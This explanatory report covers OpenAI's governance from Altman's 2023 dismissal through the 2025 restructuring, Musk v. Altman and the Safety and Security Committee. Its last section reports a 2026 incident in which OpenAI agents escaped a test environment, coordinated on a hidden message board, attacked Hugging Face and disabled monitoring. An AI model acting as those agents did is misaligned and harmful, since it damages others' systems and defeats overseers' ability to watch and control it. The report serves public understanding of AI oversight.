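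On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab at the company. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. They told the directors, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to be safe. Murati signed the letter, and Sutskever also supported Altman's return in writing.

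Employees had money at stake too. Press reports that autumn had described a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. OpenAI capped employees' returns as well as investors', but the cap did not reduce the financial interest of anyone who hadn't reached it. Nobody can tell from the signatures how many people were defending Altman, their work or the sale. Investors were considering whether to write down their stakes to zero, according to Weiss.

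Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive. Brockman came back as president. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and former Twitter chair Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get seats on this initial board.

Altman testified in 2026 that he returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reports that an opposing lawyer questioned him about his conditions for returning, which the lawyer said included the removal of the old board and a new one vetted with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

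### What the directors and executives said under oath

That testimony comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now controls its competitor xAI. He sued in 2024, claiming OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk's lawyers wanted to make Altman look untrustworthy, and a ruling against OpenAI could have helped xAI. But the witnesses were under oath, and several had worked closely with Altman.

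Toner testified that no single event led to the dismissal. She described a "pattern of behavior" relating to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", Ortutay and O'Brien report. She said the discussions began after Sutskever confided his own concerns to her. Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

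Some of the complaints concerned release decisions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and more than 100 million people signed up within two months. Toner testified that the board learned of the launch through social media, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said. Managers ordinarily decide on launches, but OpenAI's board was supposed to put the mission ahead of revenue, and it had no chance to object before ChatGPT was released.

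Other complaints involved the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft set up to review new models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that Microsoft had made GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, available in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists this release among the warning signs that led the directors to act.

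Journalist Keach Hagey also covers these events in her 2025 book *The Optimist*. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), the directors found that Altman had not told them about the India test and had misrepresented which improvements to GPT-4 had passed safety review. The accounts of the India test agree, but they are secondhand and do not establish how much Altman knew when it began.

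Murati gave the most specific evidence about a safety review. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said in her deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, when in fact they had not. Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". If her account is accurate, an executive could bypass the company's main check on releases by making a false statement to a colleague, and the directors would have had no way to notice.

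Relations between Altman and Toner also broke down over a paper she co-wrote, published in October 2023, that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said on a podcast that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. The board was already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. McCauley also testified that Altman was not open enough with the directors for OpenAI's unusual structure to work.

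Altman denied the charge of dishonesty, testifying that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and attributing the conflict to "misunderstandings". The witnesses against him describe the same pattern of behavior, but much of the record concerns private conversations, and only the participants know what they meant. The ChatGPT complaint is easier to assess because it does not depend on anyone's intentions.

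### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not their report.

WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the directors, rather than from concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. It concluded that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. Taylor told reporters that the review also found the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024).

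The finding about safety and the testimony about ChatGPT and GPT-4 can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Toner complained that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, or count on him to inform them at all. She did not testify that they considered GPT-4 too dangerous to release. WilmerHale treated this as a problem of trust, but false or missing information about safety reviews is also a safety problem for a board that must judge whether a release is safe, even if the model turns out to be harmless. OpenAI's summary does not mention the India test or the Deployment Safety Board, so outsiders cannot know how WilmerHale judged those complaints.

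The board's account of its procedure is harder to reconcile with WilmerHale's findings. In its statement of November 17, the board claimed to have followed a "deliberative review process". WilmerHale accepted the statement as an accurate account of the decision and the reasons for it, but also found that the directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without a full inquiry and without giving Altman an opportunity to respond. WilmerHale may have thought that the board considered the decision carefully but investigated it badly, though the summary contains no explanation.

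The review's independence was limited because the new directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to leave would have undone that agreement. The findings could still be correct, and several of them favor the old board, but the directors' position is a good reason to want the full report. After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman became a director again. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers.

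### Why the board could not make its decision last

In a narrow legal sense, OpenAI's structure worked as its designers intended, although one explanation of the episode is that it was too weak. Four directors with no duty to maximize profit removed the head of one of the world's most valuable startups in a day, and no investor had a vote to stop them. The law firm WilmerHale confirmed that the directors were entitled to do this.

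The structure left directors dependent on the chief executive for information about the company, including any evidence that might count against him. They had legal authority to stop a release, but no procedure ensured they would hear of one in time. The board was also small enough that one director's change of mind could matter a great deal. When Sutskever switched sides, the remaining three directors lost the insider who had started the discussions.

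Others blame how the directors handled the dismissal, and the evidence for this is strong. The directors gave investors and employees no warning and cited no specific conduct. They also seem to have had no plan for keeping the staff, since their interim chief executive signed the letter against them within three days. A statement to employees that weekend, quoted by Fortune (2023), ruled out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". This left employees with little reason to believe the mission was at stake.

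A better explanation of the dismissal might have kept the board some support, but the directors had reasons for saying little. Much of their evidence came from executives who had spoken in confidence and still worked for Altman. Giving Altman early notice would have allowed him time to organize his supporters. In their letter, employees rejected the view that OpenAI was neglecting safety, so an open appeal to safety might not have persuaded them.

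The third explanation, which Weiss favors, is that OpenAI depended on people and money that its directors did not control. He argues that anyone studying power in an AI startup should ask who is most indispensable to its survival. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft were the most indispensable, and they wanted the same thing. Employees at any company can threaten to resign, but Microsoft's offer of jobs made it easy for OpenAI's staff to follow through. Microsoft also had a license to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it.

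Weiss uses a simple model to show why even perfectly public-spirited directors may give in to such pressure. A startup's product has some value to society, which is negative if the product does more harm than good. A safety feature would raise that value by 10. An investor who cares only about profit threatens to cut off the company's funding, which would close it, unless it releases the product immediately without the feature. Closing the company has a value of 0.

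| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Directors' choice without the threat | Directors' choice under the threat | Loss to society from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Do not release | Do not release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the directors give in because a less safe product that still does some good is better than none. They would resist only if they thought the product harmful overall, as in the other two rows.

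The directors faced a harder choice in November 2023 than the one in Weiss's model. If they had held out, OpenAI's researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have stopped a release. For the directors, that outcome could be worse than closing the company. Sutskever testified that he supported Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, which is the reasoning the model predicts.

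Novo Nordisk kept its patents, factories and approved drugs when the foundation replaced the board, whereas OpenAI's most valuable asset was a group of researchers who could leave within days and whom no charter could order to stay. OpenAI could have reduced the danger by raising money from more investors and buying computing power from more than one supplier, but either would have taken years.

Dependence therefore best explains why the board lost, and poor execution helps explain why it lost within five days and with almost all the staff against it. Directors might still be able to hold back a model. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatened everyone's work and the share sale. A three-month delay to one model would threaten employees and investors much less, and directors could defend it with test results rather than judgments about someone's character. In 2023 OpenAI had no board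 committee specifically responsible for deciding on such a delay. It created its Safety and Security Committee the following year.

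## The 2025 OpenAI restructuring and the safety duty in its charter

In December 2024, about a year after Altman's return, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and run all of OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would own shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

Investors' conditions made the restructuring urgent. The $6.6 billion they put in in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company with no caps on profits, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026). By spring 2025, a further $40 billion depended on OpenAI finishing the restructuring that year.

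### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI could not make this change on its own authority, because a nonprofit must use its assets for its stated purpose. A charity's beneficiaries are usually too many and too scattered to defend that purpose in court, so state attorneys general do it for them. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere.

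Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan came out. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation, and the two offices worked together.

The best-organized opponents were Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. In *An Open Letter* (April 2025), the coalition argued that building AGI is not itself the mission, and that directors would breach their duty to the beneficiaries if they gave up control over how OpenAI builds it.

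On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. A week later, Not For Private Gain replied that control was not enough because, by default, the new company's directors would have no duty to put the mission first unless its certificate of incorporation gave them one. OpenAI (2025) defended its plans in a May 15 letter to Bonta's office, writing that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with the law and that many of the arguments in a critics' petition "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

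In September the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about reports linking chatbots to suicides. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, they reminded the directors that the restructuring was "subject to review" and that a company has to avoid doing harm before it can benefit humanity. On October 27 California and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding. The next day Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

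The final terms gave the coalition part of what it had asked for. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and the first plan:

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the mission outranks profit | All decisions | None | Safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the company | A minority stockholder's rights | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
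| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or roughly 9–19% | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

### What replaced the cap

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft owns 27%, and employees and other investors own the remaining 47%. The right to appoint directors comes with a separate class of stock. Fortune (2026) describes the foundation as having ceded 74% control, but that figure is the share of the company's stock that others own.

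The foundation gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. In return it received the larger shareholding and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The foundation's 26% stake is worth $130 billion, which values the company at $500 billion. If OpenAI issued no new shares, the company would have to be worth about $5 trillion before the warrant paid out. Reaching that value in 15 years would require growth of nearly 17% a year. OpenAI has called the warrant "significant additional equity" but has not disclosed how many shares it covers.

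Without that number or the full list of caps, outsiders cannot calculate whether the exchange was fair, which depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the old caps would have limited investors and employees to a combined $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit's old 2% would have brought it $10 billion, and its new 26% would bring $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old structure, and its new stake would bring $1.3 trillion before counting the warrant. The foundation therefore gains from the exchange if OpenAI becomes a very large but otherwise ordinary company, but probably loses if OpenAI captures a large part of the world economy, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

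The new stake also gives the foundation a financial interest in fast growth. In December 2026 the foundation became the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If most of that is OpenAI stock, a delay that took 5% off the share price would cost the foundation about $8 billion. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the warrant, which has a deadline, could bias decisions about releasing models. Bosch avoids this conflict by giving votes and profits to different bodies, but the OpenAI Foundation holds both.

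### The commitments that reach a release decision

The two attorneys general secured nearly the same terms. The memorandum from the California Department of Justice (2025) is the fullest public text of those terms, and several of its provisions affect who can stop a release and what they will know.

The foundation holds all of the Class N common stock, which gives its board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. Under the PBC's certificate of incorporation, stockholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though they may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carried one vote and the foundation voted its original 26% against removal, investors would need nine-tenths of the other votes, including Microsoft's. New share issues will make removal easier as they dilute the foundation's 26%. The foundation would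 still choose the replacement, so investors could remove a director for being too cautious but could not appoint a less cautious one.

The foundation's board can give up the Class N stock. The attorney general would probably learn of this in advance, because the foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to charter amendments that weaken the stock.

The PBC must have the same mission as the foundation. Soon after the restructuring, Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofits, noticed that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from its description of the mission. He wrote in Fortune that such changes signal that profit has a higher priority than safety. The change may well reveal something about OpenAI's priorities, but it did not weaken the directors' duty, because the memorandum ties that duty to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of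 incorporation, which the restructuring left unchanged.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains a committee of the foundation's board. It can require safeguards for a model "up to and including halting the release", even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit release, so it doesn't have to show that managers broke OpenAI's safety framework. A contract between the foundation and the PBC also gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

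The memorandum mentions halting only in connection with releases. The committee's approval right may also extend to training and internal use, because it oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract and to advance notice of any material change in the committee's powers.

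The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board but may attend all board and committee meetings. The chair receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. This partly addresses the lack of information available to OpenAI's directors in 2022 and 2023. It doesn't help if managers withhold information from the PBC's own board, as OpenAI's managers did from its board when they launched ChatGPT. The foundation can also demand staff, research and access to models from the PBC free of charge. If the two disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides.

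Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC, was at first the only foundation director without a seat on the PBC's board. The memorandum required a second such director within a year. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) counts nine of the foundation's eleven directors as still serving on both boards. If the foundation wanted to dismiss PBC directors for neglecting safety, most of those voting would be judging their own conduct. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide annual training meant to help these directors keep their two roles separate.

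The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, whereas the PBC statute requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not published its first report. Senior managers must also be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell the attorney general about a coming release, a safety incident or a decision by the SSC, so unless someone raises the matter at a meeting, the state may learn of a dangerous model at the same time as the public.

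### What the mission-only clause forbids

The PBC's certificate also requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter change how a board manages the company.

In the earlier example, a three-month delay to fix a finished model that helps people break into computer networks would cost $1 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary PBC may weigh that loss to stockholders against the danger and release the model anyway, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider the loss at all. If their minutes record that they released the model to avoid it, they have broken the charter.

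All of this applies only to "safety and security issues", which the memorandum does not define. OpenAI has not published its own interpretation either, according to Not For Private Gain. In practice, the PBC's managers and directors will often be the first to decide whether to treat a question as one of safety or of business. The SSC can overrule them by taking up the question, because the clause expressly covers all the committee's decisions. The clause clearly covers a new frontier model that the committee reviews. Military contracts and cuts to the safety research budget are harder cases. Not For Private Gain criticizes the clause for not expressly covering lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests may also conflict with its mission.

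Even on a question of safety, a director can argue that revenue serves the mission because the billion dollars will pay for next year's safety research. This reverses the argument at ordinary companies, where directors justify spending on safety by saying it serves profit. No court has decided whether OpenAI's clause allows the revenue argument, but its wording probably does, since money for research is different from money for stockholders. However, nearly all revenue can pay for something useful, so a judge who accepted the argument without evidence would leave the clause with no effect. Directors would be in a much stronger legal position if they had asked how much of the billion would go to research and whether the research would make up for the harm.

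The clause makes no exception for charitable stockholders, so it applies to the foundation too. This counts against a similar argument, that a higher share price benefits humanity because it gives the foundation more money for curing diseases.

The PBC must use the principles of the OpenAI Charter to carry out its mission. One of them, technical leadership, gives some support to directors who want to stay ahead of rivals. But the Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. The mission is for AGI to benefit everyone, whoever builds it, so a director who cites a rival's progress should have to explain why people would be better off if OpenAI won. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise to stop and assist does not legally bind the PBC, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

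It is also unclear how closely a court would review such decisions. The safe harbor in the PBC statute protects directors when they balance interests, so it may not cover safety decisions, where the clause replaces that balancing. The business judgment rule would presumably still protect informed and honest directors who misjudged what the mission required, but it would offer less protection to directors who knowingly considered the share price. An investor might also object that a charter cannot suspend balancing that the statute requires. The attorneys general, who insisted on the clause, evidently believe it can, but no court has ruled on either question.

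The safety clause is most useful to a director who already wants to delay a release. Colleagues and investors can't lawfully object that a delay would cost stockholders too much, and the director can point to the text that rules this out. A board that wants to release can't use that argument against delay, but it can look for others.

### Musk v. Altman

The foundation's directors are best placed to enforce these rules, since they can halt a release or replace the PBC's board. Stockholders might be able to sue over a breach of the certificate, but few investors would do so if winning meant their company would earn less. Elon Musk, as a donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's original charitable purpose.

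The Media Line's *Federal Jury Dismisses Elon Musk’s $150 Billion Lawsuit Against OpenAI as Untimely* reports that Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, claimed in his 2024 lawsuit that Altman and Brockman had breached their fiduciary duties and abandoned the nonprofit mission for a commercial business backed by Microsoft. The foundation and Microsoft were also defendants. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had known about its for-profit plans for years. OpenAI also claimed that Musk was trying to help xAI, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*.

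California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2025. His office wrote that Musk had not shown how the suit served the public and seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself, according to TechRider.ro's *Procurorul general din California refuză să se alăture procesului intentat de Musk*. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the offer, and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if the nonprofit structure stayed as it was.

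The trial opened on April 27, 2026, before a nine-person advisory jury. On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted their verdict. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the jurors found any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An appeal that xAI brought there the same summer is a separate case about trade secrets.

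The lawyer Walter (2026) observes in *Musk-OpenAI Verdict Shows Value Of Early-Stage Governance* that the case ended without a verdict on the merits. It did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose or whether a donor can hold a nonprofit to its purpose. It also has little direct bearing on the mission-only clause, which did not exist when Musk sued. The practical lesson for other donors is still discouraging. OpenAI took its first investors in 2019, when it had no products and the conflict between money and mission was mostly theoretical. A donor would have struggled to prove any harm then, and by the time there was proof, it was too late to sue.

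The trial produced information that OpenAI had not volunteered. For example, Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

### Enforcement by the attorneys general

The attorneys general don't face Musk's difficulties. California can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. Both states also keep their ordinary powers over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that they could, in principle, step in if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because the committee's members would be breaching their duties to the foundation's beneficiaries. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* notes that both attorneys general agreed not to object only if OpenAI keeps to the conditions.

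Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware presented the settlement as a success. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions he secured ensure "safety will be prioritized" and that charitable assets serve their intended purpose. Jennings said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". The coalition considered the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the first plan, and it thought the nonprofit's approval rights over safety were the most important gain.

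By September 2026 the coalition had become more critical. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause, because staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier and had not stopped the tests. The incident is strong evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence of a breach of the clause, which concerns what directors consider. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the directors discussed those tests or, if they did, whether they considered stockholders' financial interests.

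On November 16, 2026, California sued both the foundation and the PBC over the attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court had ruled on the allegations when International Business Times' *California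 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) described the case.

Bonta's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither is for breach of the memorandum, although the foundation, which exists to enforce the mission, is a defendant. The choice makes sense if OpenAI has given him as little information as he alleges. In 2025 it promised him regular meetings and "timely information". A year later, he complains, it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. To prove a breach of the mission-only clause, he would need to show what the directors had in mind, whereas he can try to prove a public nuisance from what the agents did to other people's computers.

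## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee at work, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after Altman returned as chief executive, and gave him a seat on it. The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices, and its recommendations led to changes in the committee itself. The Decoder reported that September that OpenAI was making it an independent oversight body. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and kept his board seat afterward; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

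After the reform, senior managers had to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee and the full board could delay a release until their concerns were met. In the 2025 restructuring, the committee kept the power to halt a release. How well it can use that power depends on what managers bring to it and when.

### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's safety framework is the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. A model rated High could make known routes to severe harm much easier, and a model rated Critical could open new ones. A release decision goes through four stages:

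1. OpenAI's staff test the model and report on its capabilities and safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI employees, assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and may accept the remaining risk.
4. The SSC can review the decision, ask for more information, and require further safeguards or stop the release.

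Everyone involved before the SSC is employed by the company that wants to sell the model. The SSC's members answer to the foundation, but they join the process last and rely largely on reports written by employees. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a safety review between research, internal use and release. Decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the SSC oversees the process. This wording is weaker than the framework's, which makes the group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards.

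The framework is also out of date. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that opposed the restructuring, pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year but had not updated it for 17 months. The framework does not mention that OpenAI now consists of a foundation and a PBC, or that the SSC can require safeguards. It contains no safeguards for a Critical model because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level, and was supposed to stop developing such a model until it had done so.

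In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The coalition calls it a watered-down version of the first. It does not require OpenAI to stop development at the Critical level, makes outside testing optional and mostly covers models used outside the company. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks these newer rules, so the state's clearest enforcement power applies to the weaker framework.

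### Kolter's testimony about delays

Most of what the public knows about how the committee has used its power comes from two pages of trial transcript. On May 12, 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed a model. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

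The testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers submit. Kolter was under oath, and he gave a number that other witnesses could have contradicted. But he was describing a committee he chairs, at a trial in which the foundation was a defendant and had a strong interest in showing that its oversight worked.

The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. If managers wait for the committee's final review before they release a model, a request for more data holds up the launch without anyone ordering a halt. But the absence of pushback may mean either that managers accept the committee's judgment even when a delay is expensive, or that the committee has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

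OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait for better safeguards would both count as delays in Kolter's testimony. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI changed anything about the models before releasing them.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

On the day Kolter testified, AI agents in OpenAI's research environment were starting to exchange messages on an improvised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The following sequence comes from Not For Private Gain's account and OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

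| Date in 2026 | Event | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents begin using the message board | A team noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance |
| June 27 | Staff responding to suspicious activity trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation | The responders advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
| July 4 | The agents' activity crashes an internal server | Staff rebuilt the server, which erased the message board as a side effect |
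| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations | OpenAI has not publicly named who approved this |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI had still not made the connection |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible | The company moved to contain them and told the public the next day |

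About two months before the attack, staff had relevant information, and by late June they had connected suspicious behavior to a particular evaluation. The company as a whole did not recognize what had happened until a week after the attack ended. In its lawsuit, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The department adds that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face.

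It isn't public whether the SSC knew about the message board, the June 27 advice or the decision to resume testing. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but there is no evidence that it was involved before the attack.

The committee's right to information would not have solved this problem by itself. Kolter receives what the PBC's directors receive, but the early warnings seem not to have gone beyond technical staff. He could have asked about the tests, but he would have needed a reason to. The models were also still in testing, so no pending release would have brought them to the committee for a final review.

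OpenAI and California disagree about how much the company should have foreseen. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called it "entirely foreseeable". Nobody reading the May messages could have predicted an attack on that particular company. But by July 7 OpenAI knew that agents in a cybersecurity test had behaved suspiciously and crashed a server, and it restarted the tests anyway. One employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI has also acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. This supports Bonta's criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Whether directors can be liable for warnings that never reach them is a separate legal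 question.

In September OpenAI adopted rules for publicly disclosing such incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes a promise to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If the same standard had applied to reports to the SSC, it would have covered the message board in May, when staff had noticed it but did not know what it meant.

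Even a strict reporting rule works only if employees can see what the models are doing. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

### Releasing a Critical model

While OpenAI investigated the attack, it was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. When Astra approached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the company paused some of its training and testing. On August 18 OpenAI promised new safeguards and an updated Preparedness Framework, and ten days later it restarted its largest training run. On September 1 it announced in the post *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. On September 3 it began releasing Astra and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests.

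OpenAI therefore released a Critical model before it had added rules for Critical models to its framework. The precautions it listed were isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights, and more monitoring. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising these measures when it needed them. If the SSC reviewed Astra's safeguards, it had to judge them without a standard that predated the pressure to launch. OpenAI has not published what the committee decided about Astra.

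OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised revision that autumn. Its *Safety* page lists nine posts from October 7 to November 9, and none is a new version of the framework. OpenAI did publish some ideas that could go into one. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that OpenAI should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company called these initial guidelines and said it was working on a framework to codify them.

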